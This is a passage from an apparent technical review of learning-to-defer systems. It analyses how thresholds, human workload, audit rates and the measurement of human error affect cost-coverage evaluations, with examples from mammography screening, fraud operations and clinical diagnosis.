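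The first error in the pooled ranking appeared after 18.3% of images for the single network and after 72.8% for the average of two networks. Each figure depends on the position of a single error. The difference in average area is more reliable because it had the same direction in all five rounds, although the rounds are not independent, since they share much of their training data.

### Setting a threshold that survives a change in the data

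A clinic that needs a limit on errors can test candidate thresholds before using them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a procedure for systems based on language models:

1. Split the labelled calibration data into two halves.
2. Use the first half to propose thresholds and order them from strict to permissive.
3. Test them in that order on the second half. A threshold passes if an upper confidence limit on the machine's error rate among the cases it keeps is below the permitted rate.
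4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, defer everything.

The limit holds with 90% confidence for each test. Even if the machine makes no mistakes, certifying an error rate below 5% takes 45 kept cases, and certifying one below 1% takes 230. The procedure covers only the machine's errors, so to limit the system cost, a clinic would also have to include the human's errors on the deferred cases.

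A threshold tested this way is still only valid for similar data. Suppose a threshold defers 10% of sharp X-rays and 70% of blurred ones. If 20% of X-rays are blurred, the deferral rate is 22%. If an older scanner raises the share of blurred X-rays to 50%, the rate becomes 40%, even though the system still defers the same percentage of each kind. The clinic could raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 22%, but the system would then decide many blurred X-rays that used to go to the radiologist. Because such differences between scanners are common, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* warns against relying on tests from one site with one device, and calls threshold setting a critical task in breast screening.

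*SHIFT-JEV* uses separate thresholds for the kinds of data it recognizes. For unfamiliar inputs, and for all inputs after an alarm, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on artificially altered data. A detected change can therefore lead to more deferrals but not fewer. This protects against errors, but only if the system detects the change.

Deferral can change the data a system sees later. *ReDAct* sets a threshold so that an AI agent calls a larger model a chosen number of times per task on average. To save money, the calibration runs use only the small model. Once the larger model takes over some steps, the agent reaches different situations, and the small model's later uncertainty scores change. The paper suggests updating the threshold during use until the average number of calls matches the target.

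A clinic can detect a change in coverage by counting deferrals, without knowing any correct answers, but a change in the expert's accuracy is harder to notice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that when an expert's reliability varies over time, the ideal rule has to use the expert's current chance of being right. Suppose the machine is 90% likely to be right about a group of X-rays and defers them to a radiologist who is right 95% of the time. If that radiologist retires and the replacement is right 85% of the time, the machine should now keep those X-rays. A system with a fixed score and threshold would go on deferring them at the same rate, and the chance of a mistake on each one would rise from 5% to 15%.

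## Does the share of deferred cases measure human workload?

The share of deferred cases measures human workload only if every deferred case takes the same effort and the system creates no other work for people. Both conditions usually fail. Deferred cases tend to be harder than average, and some systems send the same case to several people. People also label training data and check the machine's decisions, and the horizontal axis of a cost-coverage curve doesn't count that work.

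### Hard cases take longer

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 X-rays a day and defers 300. A radiologist needs 7 minutes for each deferred X-ray but would need 3 minutes for each of the others. The deferred X-rays are 30% of the total, but they take 35 hours to read, half of the 70 hours that reading all 1,000 would take.

The difference matters for staffing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, requires the number of cases times the review time per case to be no more than the reviewers' available time. A manager who knew only the average reading time of 4.2 minutes would plan 21 hours for the 300 X-rays, or three radiologists working seven hours each, but the hospital needs five radiologists. With three, some X-rays would go unread or the radiologists would have to rush.

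*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from a study of 461,818 women at 12 German breast cancer screening sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still read all of them. When reading with AI support, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

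The study also considers leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread, and calls this a 56.7% reduction in workload. Using the measured times, we calculate that it would save only about 43% of the reading time, because the 43.3% of examinations that radiologists would still read account for about 57% of that time. Fewer cases would also go to a consensus conference of at least three radiologists (90 per 1,000 women instead of 111), so the total saving could be somewhat larger.

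Part of the difference in reading time may come from the tag, because radiologists could see it before they opened an examination and the software offered a separate list of normal examinations for faster reading. A reader study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, also timed radiologists without AI, which avoids this problem. Consultants took 88.1 seconds for mammograms with cancer and 73.1 for those without, a difference of 21%. For senior residents the difference was 8%. A mammogram with cancer isn't necessarily difficult for a machine, so these figures support the general pattern but don't show how much longer deferred cases take.

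Two systems with the same deferral rate can also need different amounts of human time. In the ten-case example, the confidence score defers C, A and B first, and the expert-aware score defers A, F and B. Both leave two errors. If A, B and C take 7 minutes each to read and the other seven cases take 3 minutes each, all ten take 42 minutes. The expert spends 21 minutes on the three cases the confidence score defers and 17 minutes on the three the expert-aware score defers.

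### Counting experts instead of cases

A deferred case may need more than one person. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each examination, and about 12% of examinations then went to a consensus conference. Some researchers therefore count human answers instead of deferred cases.

*Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) measures cost by counting human answers. Its system, LECODU, chooses how many people to ask about each image. It can use the machine's answer alone, the answers of one to three people, or both together. Each human answer costs one unit, so the total for 10,000 test images can range from 0 to 30,000, although the plots stop at 10,000.

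The same number of human answers can correspond to very different coverage. With 10,000 images, a method that asks at most one person per image uses 10,000 answers only if it defers every image, which gives it a coverage of 0. LECODU could use the same number by asking three people about each of 3,333 images and leaving the other two thirds to the machine. On an ordinary cost-coverage curve, LECODU's human workload would look only a third as large as the other method's.

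The same axis value can also represent different numbers of human answers when the datasets differ in size. Chaoyang has only 1,435 test images, but Zhang and colleagues stretched its axis to the same range as the others, so 10,000 units there stand for 1,435 human answers.

LECODU was more accurate than the competing methods at equal numbers of answers. But it picks people at random, as if they were interchangeable, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. On Chaoyang, the pathologists' accuracy ranged from 86% to 99%. The number of answers also doesn't measure how long each one took or whether one person had to give most of them.

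### Limits for each expert

If one expert were better than the machine and all the other experts, a system without workload limits would send that expert every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* addresses this with DeCCaF, a method that gives each expert a quota for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. The quotas can change between batches without retraining, so the method can allow for shifts and days off.

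DeCCaF first estimates how likely the machine and each expert are to be right about each case. A constraint-programming solver then assigns the whole batch at once, maximizing the expected number of correct decisions while keeping to the quotas. If some errors are worse than others, DeCCaF accounts for this through weights in training.

Assigning cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two analysts can each take one of two alerts. The first analyst has a 95% chance of being right about alert 1 and a 90% chance of being right about alert 2. The second has chances of 90% and 60%. If the first analyst takes alert 1 because she is more likely to get it right, the second must take alert 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the alerts raises it to 1.80.

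The experiments used synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The six scenarios combined two alert thresholds with three costs for a false alarm. Each analyst took about a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier, so coverage was about 0.1 under every method that used the analysts. The table gives the average error cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

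| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

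DeCCaF was significantly better than the one-vs-all method in five scenarios. In the first row, it was not distinguishable from random assignment. The one-vs-all method sends each alert to the analyst it rates highest, or to the next highest if that analyst's quota is full. It also trains a separate model for each analyst, while DeCCaF trains one for the whole team, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better assignment.

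The quotas are set in alerts rather than hours, so if DeCCaF sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, that analyst has more work than colleagues with the same quota. The analyst's error rate may also rise, which would look bad in a performance review. The paper suggests occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) build workload limits into training instead. They argue that radiologists usually have fixed salaries, so a system that favours accurate radiologists gives them more work for the same pay. Overwork can also cause mistakes. They cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

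The method sets a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that the machine and each expert can receive. During training, it estimates the probability that the machine or a given expert should take each case. If an expert's average probability is above the upper bound, the method multiplies that expert's probabilities by a common factor, then rescales all the probabilities for each case so that they add up to 1. Suppose an expert has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on two cases, and a colleague has the remaining probability on each. Multiplying the expert's probabilities by one third and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.33. The expert's average falls from 0.75 to 0.54, but the expert is still likely to get the first case, which suits them better.

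These bounds apply to the average over the training data, so an expert can still receive too many cases on a particular day. DeCCaF's quotas prevent that, but the system has to collect a batch of cases before it can assign any.

### Labels for training the rejector

A rejector that models the human needs human answers to learn from. Suppose the hospital collects 10,000 of them and then uses the system for 250 days, with 1,000 X-rays a day. Spread over those days, the answers add 40 readings a day, or 4% of the X-rays. If the system defers 30% of X-rays, humans therefore do as many readings as they would at a deferral rate of 34%. A fair comparison would let a confidence threshold, which needs no human answers, defer 34%. If the hospital has to retrain after six months with another 10,000 answers, the extra work doubles.

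With several experts, the standard training methods need every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* queries at most one expert per case. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate rejectors that still fit the data. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to query that expert when the candidates disagree strongly about that expert.

On ten public datasets, the algorithm reached similar accuracy with less than 40% of the usual answers. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one expert per case. One dataset has 26 experts, so the limit alone cuts the answers to less than 4% of the usual number. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one class and guessed on the others. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work with people whose strengths are less distinct.

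Organizations may already have some of the experts' answers. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per alert, which a fraud department can take from its records. Nguyen and colleagues' method also allows for missing answers, and they tested it with up to 70% of each expert's answers removed. Staff turnover creates a need for more labels, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues that adapts to a new expert from a small set of examples.

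Labelling and deferral can also be the same work. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) studies a system that starts with no labels and either guesses the answer to each query or asks an expert. The expert's answer settles the query and helps with later ones. A single running total includes both the expert calls and the wrong guesses. The paper's most cautious algorithm guesses only if a query lies between earlier queries that all had the same answer, so it calls the expert less often as it learns. The theory assumes that the expert is always right, but expert calls and wrong guesses could be counted the same way without that assumption.

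### Audits of automated decisions

People may also have to check cases that the machine has decided. If nobody does, a bank may not notice for months that its model has started approving fraud. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies how many of these checks a bank should make.

In Deng's method, a fixed model gives every transaction a fraud score. The bank automates decisions in a range of scores only if recent random audits show that the error rate there is below a limit. Analysts review everything else. Auditing a transaction that an analyst would review anyway adds no work, but auditing an automated one adds a review. If a is the share of transactions the machine decides and q is the audit rate, then

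total review rate = (1 − a) + q · a

With online payment data and audit results delayed by three days, audit rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% led to total review rates of 27.0%, 23.2%, 29.5% and 37.6%, respectively. We used the formula to separate the two kinds of review.

| Audit rate | Deferred to analysts | Audits of automated decisions | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
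| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the bank has too little evidence to automate many of the decisions. Doubling the rate to 10% adds 4.7 points of audits but removes 8.5 points of deferrals. Doubling it again to 20% adds 9.1 points of audits and removes only 2.8 points of deferrals, because most of the decisions that can safely be automated already are. Total human work is therefore lowest at 10%. On an ordinary coverage axis, the 30% audit rate would appear to require the least human work, although it requires the most.

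On one day, the system approved 2,777 of 3,267 transactions and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. The analysts therefore reviewed 798 transactions, or 24.4% of the total. The evidence for automation came from 6,643 earlier audits, which found 85 errors. Allowing for chance, this put the error rate below 1.91%, just within the 2% limit.

The best audit rate depends on the setting. With no delay in the results, it was 20% for two other datasets, one of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions. The card payments had a much stricter error limit of 0.1%. Confirming that limit at 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 audits, compared with 149 for a 2% limit.

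Average workloads can also be misleading. Analysts reviewed 46% of card payments on average, but in some hours they had to review all of them. A team with capacity for half the payments would have had too much work in about 41% of hours.

Deng simulated the audits on past data and counted the reviews but did not time them. Audited cases come from the range the machine handles well, so they may take less time than deferred ones.

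### Work that follows from a decision

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in Norway's screening programme with AI would halve the reading work, from 6.5 to 3.3 working years per year. But the radiologists also have many other tasks, so their total workload would fall by only about 4.5%.

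A small change in the machine's false alarms can matter more for workload than a large change in coverage, because reading a mammogram takes about a minute in these estimates and examining a woman who is called back takes an hour. We calculate that the saving would disappear if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. The German study found no such rise. It reported that 37.4 women per 1,000 were called back with AI and 38.3 without.

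### A curve in hours or money

A curve in hours needs the human's reading time for every test case, including those the machine would normally keep. The researcher then adds up the times as the system defers more cases, and includes the other work:

human hours = deferred cases × time per deferred case + audits × time per audit + labelling + follow-up

At the hospital with 1,000 X-rays a day, the 300 deferred ones take 35 hours to read. Auditing a tenth of the other 700 takes 3.5 hours, at 3 minutes each. Producing the 10,000 training labels, at the average of 4.2 minutes each, adds 2.8 hours a day when spread over 250 days. The total before any follow-up is 41.3 hours a day, which is 59% of the time needed to read every X-ray, even though only 30% are deferred. Auditing also means the curve starts above zero human work, because people still check some cases when the machine decides all of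 them.

The best order of deferral changes too. If t(x) is the reading time and w is the price of a minute, the system should defer when

a(x) − b(x) > w · t(x)

A deferral system should therefore rank cases by expected gain per minute of human time. In the ten-case example, the human corrects the machine on A, B and D, but D takes 3 minutes while A and B take 7 each, so D should be deferred first. When the horizontal axis shows minutes instead of the share of cases deferred, the area rises from 0.17 to 0.19 for the expert-aware score and from 0.25 to 0.27 for the confidence score.

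Plotting the curve in money also requires the price of each person's time and the cost of delay. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that the usual theory assumes a fixed cost per deferral and an immediate answer. In its model, posts wait in a queue for human moderators, and deferring more posts makes all of them wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a similar model in which reviewers skip drafts that look safe and spend more time on those that look risky. When tasks wait in a queue, the price of a minute of a reviewer's time includes the cost of delaying other tasks.

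This delay can grow quickly as more cases are deferred. Suppose deferring 24% of cases keeps a reviewer busy 80% of the time. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, the average wait is then four times the average review time. Deferring 27% keeps the reviewer busy 90% of the time, and the average wait rises to nine times the average review time.

Direct measurements from deployed systems are incomplete. Eisemann and colleagues timed radiologists only when they used the AI software, so the study could not measure how much time the software saved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) covers more than 535,000 code changes that an automated system reviewed. Their median review time was 35% lower than that of changes people reviewed. But this is elapsed time rather than hours of work, and the system handled low-risk changes, which people might also have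 reviewed quickly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI increased the amount of code. The share of accepted changes that received a substantive human review fell from about 48% to 21%, but the slowest tenth of those changes took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from at least 63 before the increase. If the number of changes doubles, reviewing 21% of them requires as many reviews as reviewing 42% did before.

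## Are the human's errors on deferred cases measured correctly?

Often nobody has measured the human's errors on deferred cases, because most cost-coverage curves use answers that people gave without a deferral system or answers from a simulated expert. Such a curve is accurate only if people would make the same mistakes on the same cases when a machine defers those cases to them.

### Where the human answers come from

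The 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues gets the human's answers in three ways. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the human is a synthetic expert who is always right about some classes and guesses on the rest. For hate speech and chest X-rays, several people annotated each case, and the benchmark takes their consensus as the correct label and one randomly chosen annotation as the human's answer. For CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and COMPAS, the human's answers are separate from the annotations used to produce the correct labels.

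Such sharply bounded skills favour methods that model the expert. When Mozannar and colleagues varied the number of classes the expert knew, their surrogate beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average and by up to 2.8. With real human answers, its largest lead on any dataset was 0.5 points.

Other synthetic experts err at the same rate on every case, which distorts the curve differently. Suppose a hospital has 200 hard X-rays and 800 easy ones. The classifier is wrong on 80 hard X-rays and 20 easy ones, and the radiologist is wrong on 60 hard ones and 40 easy ones. A synthetic radiologist with a flat error rate of 10% would be wrong on 20 hard ones and 80 easy ones.

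| Who decides | Errors with the real radiologist | Errors with the synthetic one |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 100 |
| Radiologist reads the hard X-rays | 80 | 40 |
| Radiologist alone | 100 | 100 |

Both ends of the curve are correct, but the dip between them is three times too deep. Recording the human's answers case by case, as in the ovarian tumour study by Konuk and colleagues, avoids this error.

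Drawing one annotator at random gives the curve for an average member of the group, which may not match the curve for the one radiologist a clinic employs. The random draw also adds noise. If each case has several annotations, averaging their costs gives the same expected curve with less noise.

### When the annotators also set the correct label

An annotator who voted on the correct label tends to agree with it, as noted earlier, and the resulting bias can be large. Suppose three people label an image that shows either a healthy or a diseased lung, and all three are guessing. They all agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise, two of the three match the majority. A randomly chosen annotator therefore matches the "correct" label with probability

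¼ + ¾ · ⅔ = ¾

No classifier can match a label decided by three coin flips more than half the time. Deferring such images therefore seems to gain 25 percentage points, even though the human knows nothing about them. Many systems also defer ambiguous images first, so this false gain gets a large weight in the area under the curve.

The bias is smaller when annotators are more accurate. If each is right 80% of the time, independently, a random annotator matches the majority 84% of the time. A perfect classifier would match it only 89.6% of the time, because the majority is sometimes wrong. Adding annotators also reduces the bias. With 30 votes, an annotator who guesses at random matches the majority about 57% of the time instead of 75%. The best remedy is to leave the chosen annotator out of the vote, as Mozannar and colleagues do in their pneumonia example, but their benchmark doesn't do this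 for hate speech or X-rays.

### The break-even accuracy

Deferring a set of cases makes the system more accurate only if the human is right more often than the machine on that set. Let s be the set's share of all cases, and let A(h) and A(m) be the human's and the machine's accuracy on it. Nothing changes outside the set, so

change in system accuracy = s · (A(h) − A(m))

This formula doesn't include the human's accuracy on all cases. In the ten-case example, the human is right on eight cases overall, but on only two of the first four deferred by the confidence score. Deferring those four still helps, because the machine is right on only one of them. But the condition applies only to the deferred set as a whole, and deferring just the first three and leaving the fourth, E, to the machine would be better.

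Yu and colleagues tested the condition in their Columbia River study, where they used their learned score to select days for review. The model was right on 93.05% of those days, so the predicted break-even accuracy for the reviewer was also 93.05%. System accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The break-even point therefore lies between 90% and 95%, as predicted, and linear interpolation puts it at about 93%.

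This confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real reviewers, because the simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on every day. A real reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall but only 92% of the time on the deferred days would make the system less accurate.

When some errors cost more than others, review has to be compared with its alternatives by cost, and the result depends on the alternative. From the study's costs at reviewer accuracies of 70% and 100%, we calculate that a reviewer who is right 57% of the time would do as well as using the model's labels unchecked. To match another alternative, an automatic alarm threshold set by the error costs, the reviewer would have to be right 99.4% of the time.

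### What people do when the machine has passed

Reviewers in a deferral system see a different mix of cases from the one on which most human answers were recorded. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of deciding whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of the project's images are empty, compared with 54% of those the system deferred. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred. In the historical data, a single volunteer matched the consensus on 96.1% of images, but most of those images were easy.

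Bondi and colleagues tested whether the wording of the handover matters. They recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. We calculated the last two figures in the table from the averages in the paper.

| What participants were told | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
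| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants inferred the images were difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't record response times, which could have tested this. If the effect were the same at a deferral rate of 30%, it would change the system's accuracy by about one point, more than most differences between methods in the 2023 benchmark.

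Showing people the model's prediction did harm because they followed it most when they were unsure. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Most people had already agreed with the model on the images it got right, so there were fewer mistakes for the prediction to correct.

The participants were also less accurate on images the model got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 50.5% of these images, compared with 66.3% of those it got right. At these rates, people would be right on about 60% of all the images the system deferred, barely above the break-even accuracy of 57.7%. This is a rough estimate, and paid online workers may be less skilled than the project's volunteers. Two experts who took the same survey also did better when told that the system had deferred, but Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to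 hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

A later experiment found a harmful effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*) gave 259 clinicians written cases, based on real records, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians (125), chosen at random, saw all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

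On the conditions where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI. Seeing the predictions lowered this to 50%. Withholding them recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They apparently took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not.

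A curve that counts all errors equally can hide a change in the kinds of errors the human makes. Suppose that on the deferred cases, a doctor makes four misses and six false alarms before deferral begins, and six misses and four false alarms afterward. The error count is still ten, but if a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 10, the total cost rises from 46 to 64.

The study has weaknesses as a test of deferral. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The model also withheld only some of its predictions for a patient, whereas most learning-to-defer systems give the human the whole case with no predictions. Still, the two experiments together show that recorded answers can overestimate or underestimate the errors of people who know that a machine has deferred.

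Fatigue adds a measurement error that depends on coverage, because the human's recorded answers stay the same whether the human reads a tenth of the cases or all of them. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 4% of X-rays when reading 300 a day and on 6% when reading 600. A curve based on the 4% rate would show 24 human errors at 600 X-rays instead of 36. With fatigue, each extra deferral also makes the human more likely to make mistakes on other cases.

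### Estimating the effect from a running system

A running system records how people behave after deferral, but not every answer needed to draw a cost-coverage curve. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* treats deferral like a medical treatment and compares each case's outcome with what would have happened without deferral. How much a developer can learn from this comparison depends on which answers are available.

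| Answers available | What the developer can estimate |
|---|---|
| Human and machine on every case | The gain on every case, and so the whole curve |
| Machine on every case, human on deferred cases only | The gain on each deferred case |
| Machine on kept cases only, human on deferred cases only | The average gain for cases near the threshold |

A prepared test set fits the first row. An online platform that moderates posts might fit the second, since it can run its model on deferred posts at no risk. If it defers 30% of posts, it can draw the curve at deferral rates from 0 to 30% by simulating a higher threshold for deferral. It can't draw the curve above 30%, because no human has judged the posts that the machine kept.

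The average gain on the deferred cases is the human's accuracy minus the machine's, the same difference as in the break-even condition. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* distinguishes this gain from the gain in system accuracy, which is the average gain multiplied by the deferral rate. In its hate speech test, deferring 10% of cases improved accuracy on those cases by 29.5 points, and therefore system accuracy by about 3 points. Sending every case to the human improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. On galaxy images, the average gain was negative at coverages below 0.7. It was 7 to 10 points at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9, but not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

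The same calculation works for groups of people. On chest X-rays at a coverage of 0.8, deferral improved accuracy on deferred male patients by 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and not distinguishable from zero. Those gains could still be real, so the paper's conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women is too strong. But the difference is a good reason to collect more data.

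The third row covers a hospital where doctors used to diagnose everyone and a model now decides some cases. No doctor sees the patients the model keeps, and the model may not have run on the others. The hospital can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff. Patients with deferral scores just above and just below the threshold should be similar, except that a doctor diagnoses those above it and the model diagnoses those below. If the doctors are right on 88% of the patients just above the threshold and the model is right on 84% of those just below, deferring improves accuracy by about 4 percentage points near the threshold.

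This local gain gives the slope of the curve at the operating point. If it is positive, deferring slightly more cases would make the system more accurate, and if it is negative, deferring slightly fewer would. In a test on synthetic data, the estimate was −36 points at a coverage of 0.2 and +49 points at 0.6. It was close to zero between 0.4 and 0.5, where the system was most accurate. On real datasets, most estimates were too imprecise to be useful, partly because few test cases lie near any given threshold.

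The design assumes that neither the human's nor the machine's accuracy jumps at the threshold for some other reason. Data can disprove this assumption but can't confirm it. The causal framework also assumes that deferring one case does not affect the outcome of another, which is false if extra cases tire the reviewers. A gain measured at the current threshold may change at a new one, because the reviewers would see different cases.

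A hospital can collect some of the missing answers by sending doctors a small random share of the cases the machine keeps. The audits in the previous section could also do this, provided the auditor answers before seeing the machine's decision. If the doctors can't tell these cases from deferred ones, their answers also reflect how they work when the system is in use.

### When the machine is better than the human on average

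The human-only end of the curve used to be the natural reference for good performance, but in some tasks it now has the higher error rate. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" debate a diagnosis and choose tests step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to 박's Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), generalist doctors were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

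An earlier study in *Science* had a similar result. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency department cases.

For the hard cases, the machine-only cost is 0.17, and the human-only cost is 0.64 when the doctors have reference materials. Deferring at random would therefore add almost half an error per deferred case. Deferral can still help, but only on cases that the doctor gets right and the machine gets wrong, which make up at most 17% of the hard cases. If the doctor and the machine err independently, that share is about 6%, and a perfect rejector that deferred only those cases would lower the cost from 0.17 to 0.11.

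The area is a poor measure of such a system, as it was when Gemma was the weaker second model. If errors are again assumed to be independent, even a perfect order of deferral has an area of about 0.25, which is worse than the machine's cost of 0.17 when it decides every case. In the formula with R(u) and R(v), postponing deferral of the cases that only the machine gets right has more than four times the weight of finding the machine's correctable mistakes. Training a rejector to improve the area would therefore mostly improve the rejector at deferral rates that no hospital should use.

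The human end of this curve is uncertain, however, because it can depend heavily on how researchers collect human answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 22% to 36% just because they could look things up. They were also generalists, while 박 notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. If specialists were right on 70% of the hard cases, the human-only cost would be 0.30 instead of 0.64. If their errors were still independent of the machine's, the share of cases worth deferring would double to about 12%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, but Microsoft has announced a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.
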